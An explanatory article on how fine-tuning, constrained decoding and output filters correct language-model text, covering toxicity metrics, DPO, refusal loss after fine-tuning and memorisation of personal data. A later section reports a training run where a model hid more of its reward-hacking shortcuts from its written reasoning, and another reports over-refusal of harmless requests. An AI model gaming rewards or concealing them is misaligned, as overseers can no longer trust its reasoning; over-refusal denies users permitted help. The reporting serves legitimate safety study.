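# How fine-tuning, constrained decoding and output filters correct AI-written text

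## How a language model writes, and where its output can be corrected

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. Chatbots and writing assistants produce text by running the model repeatedly, adding one word or piece each time. The result is usually fluent, but it sometimes contains things the system's operators want to keep out, such as a grammatical mistake, an insult or somebody's phone number.

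Developers can correct a model's output at three points. *Fine-tuning* changes the model itself through further training. *Constrained decoding* and *steering* leave the model unchanged but alter its word choices as it writes, by forbidding some words or making them less probable. An *output filter* is a separate program that checks the text during or after writing and passes, blocks or changes it. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the available techniques to sledgehammers and warned that even the most advanced cannot guarantee a model will never write something undesirable. Models have improved greatly since then, but the warning still holds, partly because of how models write and partly because some faults are so hard to define.

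### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

To produce one token, the model reads everything written so far (the *context*) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, or *logits*, can be any real numbers. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1:

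$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The full list of probabilities is the *next-token distribution*. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case in which the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words:

| Next token | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
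| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The program then picks one token. Always taking the most probable one (*greedy decoding*) gives dull, repetitive text, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy case, "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100 and "that" in about 8. The program adds the drawn token to the context, the model computes new scores, and the loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end. The program never revises earlier tokens in this loop. If a draw happens to start an insult, the next distribution depends on that start, and the most probable continuation may well be the rest of the insult.

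A few settings change how the next token is drawn. *Temperature* is a number that divides every score before the softmax; low values favour the most probable token and high values flatten the distribution, as the last two columns show. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds *p*. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists both next to constrained decoding. All three are mathematically similar, because the program shrinks the list of permitted tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from them.

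The softmax gives every token a probability greater than zero, because *e* raised to any power is positive. A program that samples from the full distribution can therefore pick any token at any step. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every possible text has some chance too, however small. Training can make a phrase so rare that nobody ever sees it, but only a rule at the sampling step can bring its probability to zero.

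### What each correction needs access to

The model's computation depends on its *weights*, the numbers inside the network that are adjusted during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in huge amounts of web text, then to follow instructions using examples of good responses, and then to favour answers that people preferred over ones they rejected. The last two stages are already fine-tuning, so commercial chatbots have normally been corrected in this way before customers use them. Further fine-tuning changes the weights again, which affects every distribution the model computes afterwards. An instruction in the prompt, such as a request to be polite, changes the context but not the weights.

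Fine-tuning requires the model's weights, or a vendor willing to do the training. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. With a closed model, the vendor decides whether to offer fine-tuning and can later withdraw it. OpenAI, for example, is winding down its fine-tuning service, according to a notice that a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

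Changing the sampling step requires access to the model's scores for possible next tokens at every step and a way to alter them before a token is drawn. People who run an open model on their own machines have both. Vendors of closed models expose a handful of controls, which vary by model, particularly among newer *reasoning models* (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer), according to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*. Much of the GPT-5 series rejects requests for token probabilities, and a developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message, which states that reasoning models do not support them.

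An output filter needs nothing but the text. A school can run one on messages from a model it knows nothing else about.

Some methods fall outside this division. Developers can screen users' prompts or remove objectionable text from the training data, though Ji and colleagues cite a study in which filtering the training data made a model less likely to write harmful text but worse on standard benchmarks. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a way to reduce offensive output by slightly adjusting the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing the weights or the sampling, or editing the finished text.

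### One message with three faults

Suppose a writing assistant drafts this message:

> Their going to be late, you idiot. Call Ben on 555-0142

The message has a grammar error ("Their" for "They're"), an insult and a phone number. Fine-tuning on polite, well-edited text without phone numbers would make all three less probable, both in this message and in everything else the model writes. Constrained decoding could set the probability of "idiot" to zero and block any string of digits formatted like a phone number. An output filter could block the whole message or replace it with "They're going to be late. Call Ben on [PHONE]".

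The grammar fault shows why the point of correction matters. When the model has written "Their", the sentence can still turn out correct, as in "Their train is late". Even "Their going" can begin a correct sentence, such as "Their going home early annoyed her". A rule that checks one token at a time therefore finds no error at either point, whereas a program that reads the finished sentence can easily detect the fault. The insult poses a different problem. If the sampling step forbids "idiot", the program draws from the remaining options, and other insults may be the next most likely.

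The jobs also differ in whether a right answer exists. A short set of formal rules determines whether any string of characters is valid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. A program can therefore enforce validity while the model writes, using a *token mask*, a list of the tokens allowed at each step. Correct English has no equivalent set of rules because it is a convention that shifts over time and between dialects. Two good editors will disagree about a comma or a split infinitive, though probably not about "Their going to be late".

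Offensiveness and privacy are harder to judge because they may depend on context outside the text. "You idiot" is affectionate from a sister but may be a disciplinary matter from a manager, and somebody might also be quoting it in a complaint. Ben's phone number, 555-0142, would be harmless in a message to his brother, but the same eight characters would be a leak on a public web page. This particular number identifies nobody, because it belongs to a block that North American telephone authorities reserve for fiction.

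### Counting errors

Where no formal rule settles the matter, developers can only compare a method's decisions with human judgements and count the disagreements. Suppose people have judged 1,000 messages, and a filter has then gone through the same messages. The counts below are invented:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
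| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are offensive (80 of 125, or 64%). *Recall* is the share of offensive messages that the filter flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *miss rate* is the share of offensive messages that it fails to flag (20 of 100, or 20%), so it always equals 1 minus the recall. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable messages that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The same arithmetic works for phone numbers and grammatical corrections, but the consequences of errors differ. Missing a phone number is usually worse than masking a date by mistake. In grammar correction, a false alarm is called an *over-correction*, and a writer may mind it more than a missed typo.

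Most filters compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common the fault is. If only 60 of 10,000 messages are offensive, the same filter catches 48 of them but also flags 5% of the 9,940 acceptable messages, which is 497. Precision drops from 64% to 9%. Fault rates this low are realistic. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models continued 1,000 sentence openings, 100 times each. A classifier judged 0.6% of the continuations by one of them, the open model OLMo, to be toxic.

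### Toxicity scores and the RealToxicityPrompts test

Human judges are slow and expensive, and reading abuse all day harms them, so researchers on offensive language mostly use a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. A *toxicity score* is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or threatening. For nearly a decade the usual source has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

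In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a test on Perspective's toxicity scores that researchers still use. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, in up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the continuations. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

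GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, crossed that line for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, at 87% and 50%. The 25 attempts inflate these figures a good deal. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance per continuation would produce the 48%.

Most of the prompts now elicit little toxic text, so Saglam and Kalogerias test only on a "challenging" subset of 1,199. On a toxic subset of similar size, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured an expected toxicity of 17.7% for instruction-tuned models and 41.9% for models that developers had fine-tuned further on worked examples of reasoning. Neither figure is comparable with OLMo's 0.6%, because the prompts are harsher, the classifier is different, and expected toxicity averages scores while the OLMo figure counts toxic continuations.

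All of these numbers come from an automatic classifier, Perspective. Gehman and colleagues checked it by hand on two samples of 100 texts. Their judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the human-written texts and 80% of those from GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% to support their threshold of 0.5, but they are scoring machine-written text, so the 80% figure is more relevant.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the toxicity scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.5 means that a text looks as typical of the toxic half as of the harmless half, so it doesn't change the estimate from the base rate. In a collection where 1% of texts are toxic, a text with that score has roughly a 1% chance of being toxic. Gehman and colleagues treat the scores as probabilities, which would make the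 chance 50%.

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it or to whom, so the sister and the manager get the same score for "you idiot". Hartmann and colleagues also collect cases where the score is plainly wrong, such as an insult that scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Some developers have used Perspective both to train models against toxicity and to grade the results, so the grades cannot reveal Perspective's own mistakes.

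The scores also change over time because Jigsaw has retrained the classifier, sometimes without announcing it. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the continuations used in HELM, a public comparison that then covered 37 models, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

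The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not score new text after that. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare later classifiers with it on those snippets.

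## Fine-tuning a model to avoid offensive language

Developers can make a model less likely to write insults by training it further. The usual methods use clean text, examples of good answers, scores for the model's own answers, or pairs of better and worse answers. In each method, a program computes a *loss*, a number that falls as the model's probabilities approach what the trainers want. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats both steps hundreds or thousands of times.

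### Continued training on clean text

The simplest method continues the original training task, predicting the next token, on text without offensive passages. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Clean text contains no insults, so it gives the model no example of what to avoid. Insults become rarer only because other words gain probability and the probabilities must sum to 1.

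Trainers who delete offensive passages also lose whatever else those passages contained. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote them instead. They took a collection of hateful statements about social groups and had a language model with 3 billion weights reword each one while keeping its meaning. They also trained a smaller model on the hateful statements and ran it alongside the rewriter. Wherever the smaller model favoured a token much more than the rewriter did, the program lowered that token's score. The program generated several versions of each statement at different temperatures and kept the one that best balanced low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

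Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four older models on the rewritten statements. The table gives the toxicity probability, measured as in RealToxicityPrompts but with different prompts and a different classifier, Detoxify.

| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
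| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 10.7 | 25.0 |

*Perplexity* measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A value of 20 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The values here were measured with LLaMA2-7B, and the increases suggest that the fine-tuned models write less fluently. Their text is also more repetitive, with 40% to 51% fewer different word pairs relative to its length. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by one to four points.

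The untreated GPT2-XL scored 0.54. The paper's abstract gives its starting score as 0.42, which is the score of the best earlier methods. Most of the improvement depended on lowering token scores during the rewriting. When the rewriter was guided only by its instructions, GPT2-XL still scored 0.48 after training on its output.

Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to help choose the rewrites and to grade the final models, so some of the gain may reflect wording that Detoxify in particular scores low. They also recommend the method for keeping toxicity out of a model from the start, but their experiments don't test that, because all four models had already been trained on ordinary web text.

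### Supervised examples of good answers

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to pairs of a request and a good answer, usually counting only the answer's tokens. For the request "Tell Ben he's late again", a writer might supply "Ben, it's ten past. Are you on your way?" Training then raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the request and the tokens before it. Some examples can be refusals, such as a request for a racist joke paired with an answer that declines.

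The method is easy to run and sets a model's general manner well. But like clean text, each example shows the model an acceptable answer and no unacceptable ones. If "Where are you, you idiot?" was the model's second choice, nothing in the example directly lowers its probability. The model also learns whatever else the examples have in common, so if all of them comply with the request, it learns to comply.

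### Reinforcement learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, so an insult that the model actually tends to produce can count against it. The score, or *reward*, often comes from a second model. People compare two answers to the same request, and trainers fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a number $r$, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people chose:

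$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model scores a polite answer 2 and an insulting one −1, it predicts that people will prefer the polite answer 95% of the time.

The model then answers a large number of requests. The program raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. To stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, trainers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the model's own answers, is

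$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

A toxicity classifier can also provide the reward, but its errors then carry over into training. The model would lose almost no reward for using the Hindi insult that Perspective missed. Researchers call behaviour *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward without doing what the trainers intended.

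### Preference optimisation and the DPO loss

Sampling fresh answers and scoring them throughout training takes a lot of computation. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids both steps. It needs only a fixed list of prompts, each with a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, and trains the model on them with this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

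Each fraction divides an answer's probability in the current model by its probability in the original model. A fraction above 1 means training has made the answer more likely. The bracket is the preferred answer's gain minus the rejected answer's gain, and the loss falls as this difference grows. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, as in the reward model, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off.

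Take the request about Ben again, with invented probabilities that are far larger than those of real answers:

| Answer | Original model | After some training | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben, you're late. Please call." (preferred) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| "Ben, you're late, you idiot." (rejected) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The original model gave the insult twice the probability of the polite message, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes in the probabilities. After some training, the bracket is 0.41 − (−1.39), or about 1.79. The loss is then 0.15 with $\beta$ = 1 and 0.61 with $\beta$ = 0.1, a common choice.

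A small $\beta$ therefore lets each pair keep influencing training for longer. With $\beta$ = 1, a pair's push on the model falls to half its initial strength once the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has tripled. With $\beta$ = 0.1, that ratio must grow 59,049-fold for the same drop, so the model can move much further from where it started.

The loss depends only on the difference, so it can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the probability of the polite message dropped from 0.02 to 0.01 and that of the insult from 0.04 to 0.0033, the loss would be the same as in the table. The lost probability would go to answers that appear in neither column of the training data, and nobody has checked whether those are polite.

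In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried DPO on medium-sized GPT-2. They prompted the model with sentences from Wikipedia and used its normal continuations as the preferred answers. For the rejected answers, they used a program that pushed the same model towards toxic wording. This gave them 24,576 pairs without human judging, and the model stopped improving after about 6,000 of them. On the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

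### What changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how the training had produced this drop. GPT-2 medium represents each position in a text as a list of 1,024 numbers, which passes through 24 layers. Each layer has 4,096 *neurons*, and each neuron adds to the list a fixed vector of 1,024 numbers, its *value vector*, multiplied by an *activation* that depends on the text so far. Some value vectors raise the scores of recognisable groups of tokens when their neurons are active. One raises the scores of swear words, for instance, and another raises those of words like "idiots" and "stupid".

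Lee and colleagues found the offensive value vectors by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input instead of its text. They trained it on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless, and it was right 94% of the time. They called the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe "toxic vectors". Subtracting one of these from the last layer reduced the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

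DPO had hardly changed the model's weights. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they are the same. Every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original. The trained model still had everything it needed to write abuse, but it activated the toxic vectors less on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes, spread over the layers, shift the internal numbers away from the regions that trigger these vectors, so the training bypasses the model's ability to be offensive without removing it. They could bring the old behaviour back with a small change to the model.

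Later work supports part of this. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and three newer models and also found value vectors almost unchanged after DPO. Andrew Lee is an author of both papers. To measure how much the toxic neurons contribute, the team took the original model and set only those neurons' activations to their average values after DPO. If lower activations in these neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this change should have reproduced most of it.

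Changing a model's most toxic neurons reproduced little of DPO's effect. In GPT-2, changing the top 256 reduced the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas DPO reduced it to 0.210, so these neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect. The share was 16.5% for Mistral-7B, 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% for Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues had studied only GPT-2, which fits their explanation best of the four models.

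The rest of the effect came from small shifts across nearly all neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, which left a modest net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away from it into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or against toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. When they set all four groups to their post-DPO values, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in the other two models. The four groups leave out every neuron that had moved towards toxicity, which helps explain how this could beat DPO.

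If the newer account is right, engineers can't permanently remove offensive language by deleting a small set of neurons, or inspect such a set to confirm that the training worked. In both studies, DPO makes toxic text less likely through very small changes to weights that still encode it.

### How later training weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, which can undo some of the earlier correction. The reasoning-trained models in Kini and colleagues' comparison were more toxic, which suggests that this happens. The most detailed evidence on the problem concerns refusals of harmful requests, which developers train with the same methods as polite wording.

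In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. Three of the five datasets contained general instructions or coding tasks, and the other two contained exam-style questions in mathematics and medicine. Most versions were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A language model then judged each version's answers to 288 harmful requests. A second model from another family checked its judgments, and the two agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA versions' answers.

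In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The change depended heavily on the type of data. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before the extra training and with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instructions or coding tasks. After training on the exam-style questions, it complied with 0.3% to 1.4%. When Cao and colleagues retrained all of its weights on the instruction and coding data, it complied with 54% to 84%. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the result by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

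A model might comply more often because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but refuses less. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original models to separate the two kinds of request, then applied them unchanged to all 138 versions. The probes read the model's internal numbers at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last of the hidden markers that prompt the model to begin its answer.

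The probes worked as well as before at the end of the request in every version, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the final marker, however, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, while versions that still refused kept 87%. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. So the models still represent a harmful request as harmful when they have processed it, and the change appears just before they generate a response.

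Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and they don't claim that the shift at the final marker causes the weaker refusals. The near-perfect separation also came partly from drawing the two kinds of request from different sources. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker from the start, and the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original gap at the end of the request. Even so, the result is encouraging for anyone who monitors a model's internal states, because a monitor built on the original model should still work after a customer fine-tunes that model.

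Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tried to prevent the damage during training. Their method freezes the model and learns small edits to its internal numbers. Before training starts, they identify a few directions in those numbers that are associated with refusing. They then add a penalty to the usual loss for any part of an edit that lies along those directions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \lVert P\delta \rVert^2$$

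Here $\delta$ is the edit, $P$ selects the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only to that part, so the model can still learn its new task. Most of their tests used deliberately harmful training data, but they also trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless datasets. The table gives compliance as a range across three sets of harmful requests.

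| Training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | With RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | With RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medicine | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

This lowered accuracy by about two points. A separate series of runs isolates the effect of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at zero, compliance was 41%; at 0.1 it was 12%, and at 0.5 it was 7%, the same as before any fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.9% as $\lambda$ rose from zero to 0.5.

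The LoRA figures for mathematics and medicine conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who trained the same Llama model on the same two collections and never saw compliance above 1.4%. Different test requests can't explain the whole gap, because both teams drew requests from AdvBench. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri may have scored responses more strictly, since their model complied with 7% of requests before fine-tuning, compared with 0.7% for Cao and colleagues' model. Differences in training length may also contribute. Cao and colleagues ran each combination with three random seeds and checked their judge against a second one, so their figures are the safer guide to how much harm ordinary exam-style data does. The stronger evidence for RefusalGuard's penalty comes from the runs that changed only $\lambda$.

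The two papers are more consistent with each other on the mechanism. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri protect directions linked to refusing, and Cao and colleagues found the loss in how the model refuses, not in how it represents harm. Both studies measured compliance with harmful requests, and neither tested whether a model loses polite wording at the same rate.

### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

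Trainers can also penalise particular wording directly, by lowering the reward whenever it appears. This can backfire. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking, in which the model gets the reward without properly doing the task.

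Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not feed into any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

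If the signs in the solutions track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were roughly 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

Penalties on offensive wording can be useful because the words themselves do the harm. If a chatbot calls a customer an idiot, a penalty that removes the word from the answer achieves its purpose. A remark about a shortcut in the reasoning, however, harms nobody, and penalizing it removed useful evidence of the shortcut.

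The comparison matters when trainers treat wording as a sign of a deeper fault. Suppose a model gives worse advice to people with foreign names and sometimes adds a slur. Penalising slurs could remove the only sign a reader would notice and leave the bad advice unchanged. Google's run did not test anything like this, and a single small run about shortcuts can't show how often it would happen, but it does give trainers a reason to apply such penalties only to the answer. A model may also need to mention an offensive word in its reasoning to decide whether a quotation is acceptable. According to Dragan and Popa, Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

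### Refusing harmless requests

Training a model against offensive or harmful answers can also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because refusing is one way to avoid giving offense. The model might refuse to explain a slur in a novel to a student, or to tell a programmer how to kill a computer process. This is called *over-refusal*, and it is the counterpart of a filter's false alarms.

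Cao and colleagues' recent probe results indicate how large the problem is. Their tests included OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests written to look harmful. In the original chat models, the probe at the final marker flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, but also 47% to 83% of these harmless ones. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of the harmless requests, but also only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones.

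These results are read from the models' internal numbers, not counted from actual refusals, although Cao and colleagues regard the final marker as a good guide to how inclined a model is to refuse. OR-Bench-Hard also contains only difficult cases. On ordinary harmless requests, the probe at the final marker raised no false alarms in any of the 138 fine-tuned versions. Over-refusal therefore looks rare in everyday use but common for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which moderators, novelists and people reporting abuse often make. Protecting a model against harmful fine-tuning could make over-refusal worse, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri do not report how often models trained with RefusalGuard refuse harmless requests.

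OpenAI changed its training in August 2025, with the release of GPT-5, partly to deal with this. It had trained earlier models to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that depends on the answer instead. An answer that breaks the content policy loses reward, and a serious breach loses more than a slight one. An answer within the policy earns more reward the more helpful it is, and a refusal can also earn some if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.

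A forum moderator might ask a model to explain a racist slur and write ten insults that use it. A model trained on outright refusals might decline the whole request. The newer reward gives a higher score for explaining the word and its history but leaving out the insults. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than its predecessor o3 on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and that its remaining mistakes were less serious.

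Partial answers are harder to count than refusals. Cao and colleagues' judges classified every answer as refusal, compliance, incoherent text, or *deflection*, meaning a lecture or a safe alternative without the help the user asked for. The reply to the moderator gives half of that help, so two careful judges could easily put it in different categories.

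## Training a model not to reveal personal data

A phone number is a single fact that a model may have learned from one web page, unlike politeness, which is a general habit that a few thousand examples can change. Developers can remove the number before training, limit how much the model learns from any one page, try to delete it from the model afterwards, or train the model to decline requests for it.

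### How personal data gets into the weights

Web text contains staff directories, court reports, old forum posts and other text that identifies people. During training, the model has to predict every token of it. Grammar and general knowledge help with most tokens but not with the digits of a phone number. If the model gives each of seven digits a probability of 0.1, the number adds about 16 to the loss. Training can reduce that only by changing the weights to make those digits more probable in that context. A model that has stored a passage in this way has *memorised* it.

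A page that appears once among trillions of tokens changes the weights very little, and later training on other text may undo most of that change. If the same page appears 500 times, training changes the weights in much the same way 500 times. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that models reproduce more of their training data when the data contains more repetition and when the models are larger.

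Repetition has a less clear effect in fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that how often a piece of personal data appeared was a poor predictor of whether the model memorised it. This may be partly because fine-tuning often goes through a small dataset several times, so the model is trained repeatedly even on items that appear only once. The same models also revealed more personal data in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish.

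### Measuring memorisation

The standard test for memorisation is to give a model the first part of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models, datasets and test procedures, so they are weak evidence about any other model.

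A model can also match a passage by guessing well. It can continue "The capital of France" with "is Paris" without having memorized any particular page. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore ran the same test on text the model had not seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue with greedy decoding.

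| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | Rate expected without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the short matches are therefore not evidence of memorisation. The 0.04% for long passages comes from a single match, and that text turned out to be in the model's training data.

Greedy decoding misses any passage in which even one token is not the model's first choice. Cooper and colleagues also calculated the probability of each 50-token continuation and counted the training passages that scored higher than almost all the unseen ones. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, they estimated that the model had memorised 2.64% of the passages, more than three times the share that greedy decoding reproduced.

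The averages hide large differences between documents. For books, the team compared each one in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of another book, *Killer Instinct*. Most of the memorised text would never appear in practice. If a continuation has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

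$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The least likely passages that counted as memorised had a probability of about $10^{-21}$, so it would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Within 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of the book would almost certainly appear word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Near copies matter for privacy because an address is still readable if a comma in it changes. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that counting near copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the measured rate of memorisation.

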